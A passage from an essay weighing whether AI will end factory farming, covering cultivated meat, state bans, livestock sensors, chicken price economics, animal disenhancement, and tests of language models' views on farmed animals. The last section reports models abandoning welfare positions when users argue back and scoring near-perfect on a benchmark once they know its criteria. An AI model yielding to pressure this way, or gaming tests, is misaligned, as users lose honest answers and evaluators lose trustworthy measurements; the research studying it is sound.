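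More capable AI might not need those data. In *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities suggests that such a system could run its own cycles of experiments or reason well from little evidence. She considers the remaining science the barrier AI is most likely to overcome. Cells would still take days to grow, and farms would use AI too. The meat company Cargill already has a computer vision system that spots meat left on the bone. Rethink Priorities suspects that AI helps cultivated meat more than it helps farms, which are closer to their biological limits, but can't demonstrate this.

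### What people choose when they have a choice

Few plant-based products matched the animal versions on taste in blind tests that the nonprofit NECTAR ran in 2025. The tests had 2,684 people compare 122 plant-based products with the originals, and at least half of the tasters rated the substitute as good or better for only 20 of the products.

There are few comparable tests of cultivated meat, because so little of it exists. In a Dutch experiment, Rolland and colleagues (2020) gave 193 people two ordinary beef burgers and told them one was cultivated. People rated that one higher, though it came in smaller pieces, which might have made it seem special. The result suggests that the idea of cultivated meat doesn't spoil the taste for people willing to try it, but the experiment didn't test whether real cultivated meat tastes as good as beef. In Singapore, 100 people who had bought cultivated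 chicken rated their willingness to eat it again at 4.41 out of 5 on average, but they had signed up in advance to buy it.

Choice experiments are less encouraging. Van Loo and colleagues (2020) asked more than 1,800 Americans to choose between kinds of burger at various prices. At equal prices, 72% of those who chose a burger picked farm-raised beef and 5% picked lab-grown meat. Most still picked beef when the researchers halved the price of the alternatives. Few respondents can have tasted lab-grown meat, so most were judging it from a description.

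People can also overstate their interest in substitutes when answering hypothetical questions. In another study, 59% of the meals people chose in a questionnaire were meat-free, compared with 36% of those they bought. Cultivated meat also doesn't appeal to many people who reject plant-based meat. In a Belgian survey, only 9% of respondents wouldn't eat plant-based meat but would buy cultivated meat, and another 9.2% might.

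A reader of McKay's essay doubted that these attitudes would affect what people buy. If two products look and taste the same and come in the same packaging, people will usually buy the cheaper one, and they can distrust a technology only if they know it was used. This argument is strongest where products aren't labelled. Governments now require labels, but an AI system that supplied people's food might not bother with them, or might decide that survivors were happier not knowing.

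### Where the law forbids it

Eight US states ban the sale of cultivated meat: Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, South Dakota and Texas. About 75 million people, more than a fifth of the US population, live in these states. All but Texas ban production too. Three of the bans are temporary, with Indiana's ending in June 2027, Texas's in September 2027 and South Dakota's in June 2031. South Dakota's governor vetoed a permanent ban the month before he signed the temporary one. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, he told lawmakers that he wouldn't eat cultivated meat himself, but that a permanent ban on a lawful product went against the state's values.

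Florida's ban on cultivated meat, the first to take effect, shows what motivates these laws. The state's agriculture commissioner, who owns a farm, argued that it would protect farmers, and Governor Ron DeSantis presented it as resistance to a "global elite", WLRN reports in *Appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). Upside Foods, which makes cultivated chicken, sued, but in March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that federal poultry law doesn't stop a state from banning a product that federal regulators allow. The court reasoned that banning a product is different from telling a factory how to operate, and it relied on earlier rulings that let states ban horsemeat, according to Mondaq's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets The Supremacy Clause*. The ruling only denied a preliminary injunction, and the company's wider constitutional challenge continues, as Fusaro notes in *Upside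 Loses One Battle Against Florida Ban on Cultured Meats*. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that the decision will encourage bans in other states.

Italy bans the production, import and sale of cultivated products that come from vertebrates. The ban may be unenforceable because Italy failed to notify the European Union (EU) properly, but there has been little for it to ban, since the EU hasn't approved any cultivated meat. Hungary also has a ban. Four or more member states with over 35% of the EU's population can block approval. McKay calculates that Italy, Hungary, Romania, France and Austria would be enough, and all five have either banned cultivated meat, considered a ban or asked for tighter rules. One reader thought an EU-wide ban was unlikely to last if cultivated meat became cheaper and cleaner than farmed meat,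 because governments would find it easier to subsidise farmers than to ban their competitors.

### Estimates of the odds

Bentham's Bulldog, the blog that published *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, puts the chance that cultivated meat will be developed at 80%, and the chance that it then displaces factory farms at 70%, for a combined chance of 56%. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a reply, keeps the 80% but lowers the second figure to about 40%, which gives 32%. Both writers expect the technology to work but disagree about what people would do with it.

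The 40% is the chance that cultivated meat, or another method that doesn't use living animals, supplies most of the world's meat. Even then, animal farming could continue on a large scale. If substitutes supplied 60% of all meat and animals supplied the rest in today's mix of species, farms would still kill about 35 billion land animals a year.

McKay breaks the process into more steps. For AGI to "solve" cultivated meat, somebody must direct it at the problem, and it must finish the science. Factories must become affordable, regulators must speed up, governments must reverse their bans, and consumers must accept the product. All of this must happen soon enough to matter, before richer people eat more animals and farming becomes entrenched. She illustrates the difficulty with five made-up probabilities:

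- 95% that AGI solves the science
- 85% that production scales up affordably
- 50% that regulators speed up
- 40% that political opposition eases
- 70% that consumers accept the product

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 11%. McKay says they are examples, not her forecast. She uses them to show that a series of fairly likely steps can lead to an unlikely outcome.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, and McKay acknowledges that they aren't. The last three might well succeed or fail together, because a public that liked cultivated meat would also want legislators to allow it. If they always went together, their joint probability would be 40%, the lowest of the three, and the total would rise from 11% to 32%. But success could also provoke opposition, since farmers have more reason to demand bans when a rival product threatens them.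 Another reader objected to treating politics as a single test, because countries might ban cultivated meat, legalise it and ban it again, so it is more useful to ask where they would eventually settle.

*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) estimates a more than 20% chance that, within 15 years, transformative AI will produce a technical plan for making cultivated meat. Such a plan wouldn't end factory farming, but it might make efforts to end it 2 to 10 times as cost-effective. The essay gives halal certification as an example of a barrier that people could start removing now.

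### Which barriers would survive human rule

To keep her analysis concrete, McKay assumes that current institutions persist and leaves out uncontrollable superintelligence. A critic replied that regulators' behaviour is irrelevant once AI has replaced the regulators. McKay answered that institutions might be "quite sticky" and that people might insist on making final decisions for longer than expected. Her analysis therefore fits the early part of gradual disempowerment better than the end, and fits a sudden takeover least.

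Slow approval of new foods would probably stop being a barrier. Rethink Priorities guesses that today's AI could cut at most 6 to 12 months from a process that takes about two and a half years, partly because human officials have to review the evidence and sign the decision. An AI-run agency wouldn't have to wait for them, though it might still test new foods carefully if it cared about people's health.

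Whether bans on cultivated meat last could depend on how AI systems take power. After a violent takeover, Florida's ban would have little force. But if people lost power gradually, AI officials might keep enforcing the laws they inherited, and no voters or legislators could repeal them. Temporary bans would then lapse, while a ban with no end date could last indefinitely. Expiry dates might therefore matter much more than they do now, when legislators can repeal or extend a ban at any time.

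Consumers' reluctance to eat animal-free products would remain wherever survivors had money and chose their own food. Where AI systems supplied the meals, that reluctance would matter only if the systems cared what people liked. Systems that didn't care could serve beans and wouldn't need cultivated meat. Cultivated meat would therefore make the most difference in futures where survivors still get the food they want.

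AI systems would face the same engineering problems as people, though they could work on them faster and build tanks with robots. The first barrier on McKay's list, getting anyone to work on the problem, is the most likely to get worse. Companies develop food for customers with money, and survivors might have little. One reader also pointed out that AI might deal with climate change by other means, such as cheap clean energy, which would remove one of the main reasons governments now have for replacing farms.

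But another reader, drawing on Friedrich's book *Meat*, thought large meat companies would have several reasons to switch to animal-free products. Cultivated meat might eventually cost less than meat from animals, patents would keep out competitors, and bird flu wouldn't stop production. These companies also have little of their own money invested in farm buildings. All of these reasons concern profit, so AI managers would have them too.

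McKay's illustrative numbers can show how much depends on the AI systems' motives. Without the three barriers from regulators, politicians and shoppers, the chance of success is 95% times 85%, or about 81%. That must be multiplied by the chance that the AI systems want to replace farm animals at all. If that chance were 40%, the result would again be 32%, but almost none of the remaining doubt would be about human behaviour.

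### Horses, insulin and rennet

People have replaced animals with technology several times, and working horses are the largest case. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and trucks did the work more cheaply. They used no fuel when idle, while horses always had to be fed, and their feed took up about a quarter of the country's cropland. The change still took some 40 years, because early tractors suited only certain jobs and farmers replaced their animals gradually. The United States now has perhaps 7 million horses, most kept for riding and other recreation.

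Insulin changed faster. From the 1920s, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered cattle and pigs. Companies worried that slaughterhouses couldn't supply enough pancreases, and genetically modified bacteria gave them a steady source of human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982. By about 2006 the main manufacturer had stopped selling pig insulin in the United States. Some patients wanted to stay on animal insulin because they felt better on it, but most had to switch when manufacturers withdrew it. A small supply lasted longer in Britain and a few other countries.

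Rennet, which curdles milk to make cheese, traditionally came from the stomachs of young calves. In 1990, American regulators approved a substitute enzyme made by modified microbes, and within about 20 years it was in 80–90% of the country's cheese. Cheesemakers chose it because it was cheaper and more consistent, and because calf stomachs were in short supply. Few of their customers knew about the change. Calf rennet survives mainly in traditional cheeses such as Parmigiano Reggiano, whose rules require it.

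In all three cases, a farmer or manufacturer chose the replacement for practical reasons, and buyers got much the same grain, medicine or cheese. Meat is different today because shoppers choose it themselves and many care where it comes from. If AI systems ran the food companies or supplied people's meals, meat might become more like rennet, an input that a producer changes without asking anyone. Exceptions such as riding horses and Parmigiano Reggiano survive because people like and can pay for them, or because a rule protects them.

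Insulin and rennet also show that replacing an animal product may not spare any animals. Pancreases and calf stomachs were by-products, so farmers went on raising cattle and pigs for meat and milk. Horse numbers collapsed because machines took over the main work horses were kept for. Farmers keep chickens and cattle mainly for meat, eggs and milk, so substitutes for feathers or leather would leave almost all of these animals on farms.

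## What automation does to farms, prices and animals

If chickens, pigs and cattle stay on farms because people still want to eat them, AI could change how those farms work. The main tool is precision livestock farming, which works as a loop. Cameras, microphones, ear tags and other sensors record the animals, and a model uses the recordings to estimate things such as an animal's weight or whether it is ill. A worker or a machine then responds, and the sensors pick up the result. *Precision livestock farming* (Berckmans, 2026) describes the technology as a support for farmers, not a replacement. In an AI-run economy there would be no reason to keep farmers in that role, but current results give some idea of how well each part of the loop works.

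### How a barn detects a cough

Lung infections spread easily among pigs in a closed barn, and pigs cough at night, when nobody is there to hear them. Eddicks, Feicht and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population*, tested a commercial cough monitor called SoundTalks on a German farm, in a room built for 600 piglets. It works in four steps:

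1. Two boxes in the alleyway record the sound in the room day and night.
2. A model separates pigs' coughs from other noises, compares the amount of coughing with the day before, and gives the room a health score from 0 (worst) to 100.
3. A light on the box shows green for a score of 60 or more, yellow for 40 to 59 and red for anything lower.
4. A worker who sees yellow or red checks the pigs and may call a vet.

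The researchers left out the fourth step. They set the lights to blue so that the person counting coughs by ear couldn't see the machine's result, and followed two groups of about 520 piglets for 39 days each. In the second group, one box turned red on day 19, and the observer recorded the worst coughing on day 20. The machine's scores matched the observer's counts only moderately, with a correlation of about −0.47 (−1 would mean the score always fell as coughing rose). The observer listened only in the mornings, which may explain some of the disagreement. The score also tended to fall when samples contained more swine flu virus, although the monitor can't identify which germ is present. Three of the eight authors worked for Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes animal medicines.

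Berckmans reports another test of the same monitor, in which the farmer didn't see its alerts. The pigs were already ill at the start, but the farmer began treating them only after ten days. He treated a second infection five days after the monitor detected it, and never noticed a third. The pigs ate much less during each infection, so earlier treatment would have helped them and the farm's income.

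In some systems, a machine also carries out the response. Berckmans describes trials in which an automatic scale weighed meat chickens every day and a model predicted how their weight would respond to feed. The chickens received only enough feed to follow a planned growth curve, which slowed their early growth so that their skeletons could develop before they put on muscle. About 1.2% of these birds died, compared with 3.1% of birds that ate as much as they liked. The trials date from the early 2000s, and a caption in the same paper gives a reduction of 4%, which doesn't match these figures. If the 1.2% and 3.1% figures are right, the system prevented deaths by slowing growth, which the industry has spent decades speeding up.

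### How often the machines are right

Models can recognise the sound of a cough very well, but finding sick animals is harder. *AI-Based Respiratory Monitoring-Guided Evaluation of Rottlerin Therapy for PRRS*, a field trial of a pig medicine, cites a cough detector that was 99.6% accurate on real farms. *Can We Reliably Detect Respiratory Diseases through Precision Farming?* found only one study that compared a system with a dependable test in field conditions and with little risk of bias, and its sample was small. The newest experiments are also small. In *Pilot Room-Level Acoustic and Physiological Monitoring of Respiratory Disturbance in Pigs*, a score combining sound with physical measurements distinguished an infected room from a healthy one starting on the eighth day, but there were only two rooms and 40 pigs.

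The best evidence on sensor accuracy comes from dairy cows. *Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 sensor systems described between 2014 and 2024. Systems for detecting mastitis, a painful infection of the udder, caught from 26% to 98% of cases. The best all-round system caught 82–95% of cases and wrongly flagged 5–7% of healthy cows.

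In a herd of 1,000 cows with 10 cases of mastitis, a system that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 6% of healthy cows would flag 9 sick cows and 59 healthy ones, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Another system wrongly flagged 0.2% of healthy cows but missed around half of the sick ones. A person can check the 68 cows flagged by the first system and treat only the 9 sick ones, but a machine that treated every flagged cow would give most of the medicine to healthy animals.

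Few animal-monitoring products on sale have been tested independently. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) found 83 products for monitoring pigs, and published tests on new herds for only 5% of them. Some of those tests may not have been independent, because the review also counted tests by a product's own developers if they used different animals. In *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies*, the figure is 14% of 129 dairy sensors. Both counts are several years old, but *Smart Animal Welfare* (Mason, Wang and Salak-Johnson, 2026) reports a persistent gap between results in controlled experiments and reliable use on commercial farms, where dust, changing light and moving animals interfere with the sensors.

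The same gap exists in weighing chickens by camera. In *Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques and Digital Image Analysis*, researchers placed each bird alone on a black platform and photographed it with a smartphone from one metre above. In a commercial barn, one camera may film 500 to 1,000 birds at once. *Characterizing locomotor behavior variability in commercial broiler flocks using large-scale video tracking* did this with 12 French flocks in 2024, in barns that held 17 to 22 birds per square metre, and its cameras covered only part of the floor.

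The response at the end of the loop is the least developed part. Only 2% of the dairy systems combined sensor data with other information, such as the cost of treatment, and none could recommend or carry out an action by itself. Sani and colleagues left out commercial products not described in a journal or at a conference, so some farms may be further ahead. AI able to run an economy could presumably do this part easily, since it would be good at judgements like choosing a treatment, but it would still depend on sensors that work in a dusty barn.

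### What one animal is worth

How the loop responds also depends on the value of each animal. Sani and colleagues note that precision dairy farming developed as a separate field partly because dairy farms have relatively few animals and each is valuable. A dairy cow may be worth a thousand dollars or more, so it pays to find and treat one sick cow, but a meat chicken is worth a few dollars, less than the cost of a vet's visit.

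Chicken farms monitor and treat the flock as a whole, for example by changing the ventilation or putting medicine in the water. They usually kill a badly injured bird or leave it to die. Very cheap robots could make individual treatment affordable, but if they also made chickens cheaper to produce, replacing a sick bird would become cheaper too. Individual care is least likely for the smallest animals, which are by far the most numerous.

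### Pig farms with 26 floors

China has gone furthest in combining automation with new kinds of buildings. African swine fever devastated the country's pig herds in 2018, and in 2019 the government allowed farms to raise livestock in multi-storey buildings. A year later Muyuan, the world's largest pork producer, opened a complex of 21 six-storey buildings. The company's annual capacity reached 81 million pigs in 2024, nearly a tenth of it in multi-storey buildings, according to Kenh14's *Cận cảnh khách sạn 26 tầng không dành cho người*, a Vietnamese report. Muyuan says that building upwards has saved it more than 1,600 hectares of farmland. Xinhua's *A glimpse of pig-breeding center in China's Zhengzhou* (2026) shows another Muyuan site, with 13 multi-storey farms on 187 hectares.

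The tallest farm is in the city of Ezhou, where another company has built two 26-storey towers next to a cement works. Lifts carry about 60 pigs up at a time, Lu reports in *Sties in the sky*. VietNamNet's *‘Chung cư’ nuôi lợn 26 tầng, thịt lợn 81.000 đồng/kg* describes separate floors for breeding, piglets and fattening, with more than 30,000 automatic feeding points. At full capacity the towers would hold 650,000 pigs and send 1.2 million a year to slaughter. Their 800,000 square metres of floor would give each pig about 1.2 square metres, including corridors and machinery. The developer also advertises labour savings, according to Pig Progress' *Under construction*.

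Most claims about how these farms treat pigs come from their owners. Lim (2026) writes in *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI* that the company uses AI to strengthen animal welfare. Plant Based News reports in *China's Biggest Pork Producer Is Putting AI-Powered Robots In Charge* that, according to Muyuan's president, 3.3 million smart devices have reduced deaths and antibiotic use on its farms. Leah Garcés, who campaigns against factory farming, saw the company's display at a trade fair and wrote that "watching for sickness and temperature changes is not the same as welfare". She said the screen showed feed conversion and the number of pigs going to market, but not whether the pigs played, rooted or got on with one another.

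Other Chinese farms have added machines to ordinary barns. In Jiangsu province, a four-wheeled robot patrols the aisle between rows of stalls and records what pigs eat and drink and any signs of disease, according to China Daily's *AI tech modernizes pig farm operations* (2026). Plant Based News reports that one supplier has put such robots on 67 farms and a simpler set of cameras and sensors on about 1,200 farms that raise pigs, ducks, chickens and fish. Researchers in Beijing have also used AI and a robot arm to vaccinate pigs automatically.

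Keeping so many animals in one place risks a large disease outbreak. Matthew Hayek, a professor at New York University, told VietNamNet that intensive farms may reduce contact between livestock and wild animals, but that a disease that got in could spread very quickly. Better monitoring could shorten an outbreak, but governments and farms would probably still kill animals en masse, as they normally do for African swine fever.

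Automation hasn't protected these companies from falling prices. Twenty-two listed producers sold about 205 million pigs in 2025, about 21% more than in 2024, according to eFeedLink (2026). By June 2026, pork was 15.9% cheaper than a year earlier. One producer, Tech-Bank, expected to lose at least 1.1 billion yuan in 2025, including 325 million yuan spent on idle or half-empty pig farms, according to Caixin Global's *How a failed pig farm investment ruined an agri tech giant* (2026).

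The government responded by lowering its target for the number of breeding sows from 39 million to 37.5 million. Sows had also become more productive, each weaning an average of 23.4 piglets a year, up from 19.9 at the start of the period, so China could produce the same number of piglets with 15% fewer sows. An AI-run economy might have no official target, but firms that lost money on empty barns would still have a reason to stop building more.

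### Tanks, ponds and insect trays

There is much less evidence about fish and shrimp. According to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, a shrimp producer using a Microsoft system raised its output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimp more closely. Output per acre doesn't measure how many shrimp died or how healthy the survivors were. Plant Based News reports in *AI Caught In 'Tug-Of-War' Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* that the company Atarraya markets its AI-controlled "shrimpbox" farms as a solution to the environmental damage from ordinary shrimp ponds.

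Indoor fish farms depend on machines even more than pig towers do. They reuse most of their water, so pumps and filters must keep adding oxygen and removing the ammonia that fish excrete. If a pump fails, crowded tanks run out of oxygen faster, and the fish in them can suffocate within an hour. Automatic control could prevent some of these disasters, but it could also lead farms to stock tanks so densely that only constant control keeps the fish alive.

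Automated systems on insect farms can control temperature, moisture and feed, but they don't look after individual insects, because a tray may hold many thousands. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* cites a Rethink Priorities forecast that insect farming could grow by more than 900% by 2033, which would mean more than ten times as many insects. The forecast is partly about AI, but growth on that scale would also need buyers, mainly makers of animal feed, and insect meal has to compete with soy and fishmeal on price.

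### When better health means less space

Peter Singer and others fear that farms would use such tools to keep more animals instead of healthier ones. A farm could do both. Suppose a barn holds 1,000 pigs and 6% die before slaughter. A monitor cuts the rate to 3%, and the farmer then adds 200 pigs, which raises the rate to 4%. Deaths fall from 60 to 48, so the farm can truthfully advertise better health, but each pig has a sixth less space.

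Farms could use some tools instead of improving their barns. In an experiment that Berckmans describes, researchers taught piglets that a certain sound meant something sweet was coming. Later, when the pigs fought, playing the sound interrupted about 75% of the attacks, though no sweets followed. This could spare pigs some bad injuries, but it could also make it cheaper to leave them in the bare, crowded pens that provoke many of the fights.

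Sensors that measured how animals feel might favour kinder treatment, but they are the hardest to make. Gómez and colleagues found no technology that could assess pigs' emotions. Mason and colleagues explain that a pig that eats less might be in pain, have a lung infection or be losing out to stronger pigs at the trough, so a farm can't work out what to change from a sensor that records only the amount eaten. Berckmans describes an algorithm designed to estimate mental stress from a pig's heart rate. It detected when a loud noise began, but average readings before, during and after the noise didn't differ significantly. No heart sensor suitable for everyday use on farms is on sale yet.

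Berckmans argues that farms have a financial reason to reduce stress, because animals get all their energy from feed, and any energy they use for fighting, fear, illness or keeping warm can't go into growth. If this is right, an AI system that cared only about profit might still give pigs a better temperature, less disease and fewer fights. It would have no such reason to make improvements that cost more than the feed they save, such as spending $10 on extra space for a pig to save $2 of feed.

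Automation can also make conditions worse when nobody understands the equipment. Berckmans says companies used to send experts to help farmers set the climate controls in their barns, but have cut back to save money. Climate control is now often worse than it was 20 years ago, and he warns that AI controllers could bring the same problem. A more capable AI could set the controls without human experts. But during gradual disempowerment, there might be a long period when people have stopped learning how the barns work and the AI isn't yet reliable enough to manage without them.

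Sam Tucker, who founded the charity Open Paws, proposes laws that would bar companies from using AI to increase stocking density and require them to disclose the welfare problems their systems detect. Under the first law, the farmer in the pig example could keep the monitor but not add the 200 pigs. That law would need someone able and willing to enforce it.

### Animals bred to suffer less

Another proposal is to change the animals, either by breeding ones that suffer less in a shed or by editing their genes to reduce or remove the ability to feel pain and distress. Philosophers call this disenhancement. According to Monsó and Hintze's *For their own good?*, the idea grew partly out of a 1980s experiment with hens that were blind from birth because of a genetic condition. The blind hens moved around less and pecked one another less than sighted hens, and they laid more and larger eggs on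 less feed.

The philosopher Adam Shriver is one of the main defenders of disenhancement. He would prefer a vegan world, but he thinks that is highly unrealistic while people in many countries are eating more meat. If farming is going to continue, he argues, it is better for the animals not to suffer. His proposal depends on distinguishing the location and strength of a pain from its unpleasantness. Shriver thinks different areas of the brain produce these two parts, so scientists might be able to remove the unpleasantness while still letting the animal sense where it is injured and how strong the sensation is.

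Monsó and Hintze agree that this would be better than present conditions. Their main objection is that it changes the animal to suit the shed, when people could change the shed instead. They also argue that bad feelings make some good ones possible. A pig that could never be bored or frustrated might never become absorbed in a difficult task. Fear and anger also help animals protect themselves and deal with others. If removing the unpleasantness of pain also stopped a pig from learning to avoid injury, the farm might have to confine it even more closely to keep it safe.

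The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without disenhancement. If people have the power to improve farms, disenhancement could distract them from doing it. Disempowered survivors could order neither better barns nor disenhancement. The AI systems or a ruling elite would decide, and they could just as well choose to give the animals more space.

Disenhancement might sometimes be the profitable choice. If distress uses up feed, as Berckmans argues, animals that felt less of it might grow more cheaply, as the blind hens did. A few companies breed the parents of most of the world's meat chickens, so a change to the breed would reach billions of birds at little cost per bird, while giving them more space would cost money for each one.

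It would be hard to tell whether breeding had reduced the animals' suffering. A breeder selecting for calm, productive animals might end up with ones that suffer as much as before but show it less. Cameras and microphones would record fewer cries and fights either way, and an owner interested only in output would have no reason to find out whether the animals suffered less.

The most extreme version would produce animals with no feelings or consciousness. Monsó and Hintze set it aside as probably unrealistic, because disgust might keep people from buying the meat. Disgust would matter less if AI systems chose the food and nobody labelled it. Such an animal would be close to cultivated meat, except that the meat would grow in a living body instead of a steel tank.

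### How many more chickens cheap production could bring

Automation would add animals mainly by making their meat cheaper. Chicken is the best test because it accounts for most of the land animals that farms kill. Costs vary between countries, so this calculation uses assumed round figures for chicken that sells for $100 in a shop today:

- Feed costs $25.
- Labour on the farm costs $3.
- Barns and equipment cost $5.
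- Chicks, energy, medicine and other farm costs come to $7.
- Labour in slaughterhouses, transport and shops costs $30.
- Packaging, buildings, fuel, profit and other costs after the farm come to $30.

Farm labour is a small part of the price of chicken because one person already looks after tens of thousands of chickens. Most of the work that shoppers pay for happens after they leave the farm.

The next step is to estimate how much more chicken people would buy at a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For large changes, a simple version of the formula is:

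**new purchases = old purchases × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity**

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for poultry in the United States are typically around 0.7. If the halving of chicken's price caused all of the tripling in consumption that Bollard describes, the elasticity was about 1.6, but this is probably too high because incomes also rose during those decades. Recent figures for pork in China suggest a much lower elasticity of roughly 0.2. VietNamNet reports that output in the first quarter of 2026 was 4.2% higher than a year before, and that the price in June was 15.9% lower. The resulting estimate is probably too low, because weak demand also pushed the price down, and the two figures cover different months.

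The table applies these three elasticities to the 79 billion chickens slaughtered for meat each year. It assumes that competition passes every saving on to shoppers.

| What becomes cheaper | New price of $100 of chicken | Extra chickens a year, elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labour is free | $97 | 0.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| All labour is free, from farm to shop | $67 | 7 billion | 26 billion | 71 billion |
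| All labour and barns are free, and feed costs half as much | $49.50 | 12 billion | 50 billion | 164 billion |

At the typical elasticity, robots that replaced only farm workers would increase the number of chickens by just 2% or so, or 1.7 billion birds a year worldwide. Annual sales of meat chickens in China alone rose by more than twice that number between 2020 and 2025, from 11.0 billion to 15.1 billion, according to a company document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filings site.

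Replacing all the workers between the farm and the shop would have a much larger effect, adding about a third to the number of chickens at the typical elasticity. With free barns and half-price feed as well, the increase would be nearly two thirds. The number triples only at the highest elasticity, which attributes the whole historical rise in chicken eating to price.

The formula becomes unreliable when prices fall much further. If half-price feed were the only cost left, $100 of chicken would cost $12.50. At an elasticity of 1.6, the formula predicts that people would buy 28 times as much as now, or about 1.5 kilograms per person per day, far more than they would want to eat. Even at 0.7, it predicts about 85 kilograms per person per year, almost as much as people in rich countries now eat of all meat combined.

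The typical elasticity may also overstate the increase because it describes what happens when only chicken gets cheaper. AI would probably make beef, pork, bread and beans cheaper too, so fewer people would switch to chicken. But people in poor countries usually respond more to food prices than Americans do, and they have more room to increase how much meat they eat.

Feed could also become expensive enough to cancel the savings from robots. If AI industry competed with farms for land and the price of grain tripled, the $25 of feed would cost $75, and the chicken would cost $112 even with free labour and free barns. At an elasticity of 0.7, people would eat about 8% less chicken, and farms would kill 6 billion fewer birds.

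Some kinds of efficiency reduce the number of animals. Berckmans argues that better monitoring lets farms meet growing demand with fewer animals than they would otherwise need. If deaths before slaughter fell from 3.1% to 1.2%, as in his chicken trials, farms would need 1.9% fewer chicks to produce the same amount of meat. Losing fewer birds would lower the shop price by less than 1%, and the extra demand would add about 0.5% to the number of chicks, leaving a net fall of about 1.4%. Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the number of chicks in this way because it doesn't prevent deaths.

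All of these estimates describe people who have their own money and choose their own food. For them, cheaper production alone could plausibly add tens of billions of chickens a year, but it probably wouldn't multiply the number of land animals on farms several times over.

Shrimp and insects are different because a small increase in spending buys so many of them. Giving everyone one more kilogram of shrimp a year would take 800 billion extra shrimp, 16 times the 50 billion extra chickens in the table.

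## What AI decision-makers would value, and which rules would last

In an AI-run economy, AI systems would decide how much shrimp or chicken to buy for people and how farms keep the animals. They might act on values learned in training, or on laws and promises that people made before losing power. Nobody can test these future systems, but researchers have tested today's language models.

### What language models say about farmed animals

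Kanepajs and colleagues presented AnimalHarmBench, an early benchmark (a standard set of test questions), in *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025). They combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios to make 2,500 questions, added others from Reddit, and scored how much each answer raised the risk of harm to animals. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (2026), Luong, Chen and colleagues say the results show systematic bias between species.

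The benchmark is a poor guide to AI models' views on factory farming. Every scenario had to make sense for every animal, so the researchers left out questions about milk and eggs. According to Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, the scoring also penalised answers that might help someone break the law, for example by rescuing animals, but treated intensive farming as neutral because it is legal. A model could score well by refusing to answer or by deferring to the law.

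The replacement, now published as CaML and Sentient Futures' *ANIMA*, has 26 questions and 13 criteria, such as whether an answer acknowledges evidence that an animal can feel pain. CaML, or Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, is a research group that tries to make AI more considerate of animals. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok 4 Fast 0.704 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.650. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 0.555 to 0.723 after CaML added about 3,000 artificial documents to its training data. A developer could presumably reverse that change just as easily. High scores may also reflect only familiarity with the grading criteria, since the benchmark's team reports that models can score close to 100% once they have seen them.

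When a test question offered a choice between saving a farmed pig and a wild boar, Claude Haiku chose the boar, partly because people can breed replacements for farmed pigs. The grader marked this as prejudice, though a reader doubted that it was. An AI that reasoned this way might see the death of any one farmed animal as a small loss.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested whether models object to speciesism, or discrimination by species. They gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat. The researchers didn't put these statements to people, but the pattern resembles opinion in Western countries, where people accept eating animals more readily than wearing their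 fur. Newer models weren't reliably more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

The researchers also had four models continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time.

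On a questionnaire that measures speciesism from 1 to 7, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while American adults average about 3.6. Yet the same models nearly always chose to save one person from a sinking boat instead of 100 dogs or pigs. When Jotautaitė and colleagues described a person and a chimpanzee as equally intelligent, the models had no preference between them. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental ability than to species. An AI that ranked animals this way would probably give little weight to chickens and even less to shrimp.

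### What happens when a user argues back

Luong and colleagues used 1,088 five-turn conversations to test whether models stick to a position on animal welfare. Each conversation opens with an everyday request that affects an animal but doesn't mention its welfare, such as a farmer's question about separating calves from their mothers at birth to save labour. The user then asks about welfare directly, so that the model takes a position. In the last three turns the user argues against that position, for example by saying that stricter standards would ruin farmers or that one person's choice makes no difference. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1.

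| Model | Raised welfare unprompted | Kept its position | Conversations in which it weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.39 | 59% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 39% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.31 | 49% |

The last column counts conversations in which the score fell by more than 0.1 between the first counter-argument and the last. Appeals to cost and to what most people do weakened the models' positions most. The average score for keeping a position was 0.60 for pets, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates, with shrimp lowest at 0.37. Much of this gap may come from differences between the scenarios, since the score moved by about 0.03 on average when the researchers changed only the animal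 and kept the wording.

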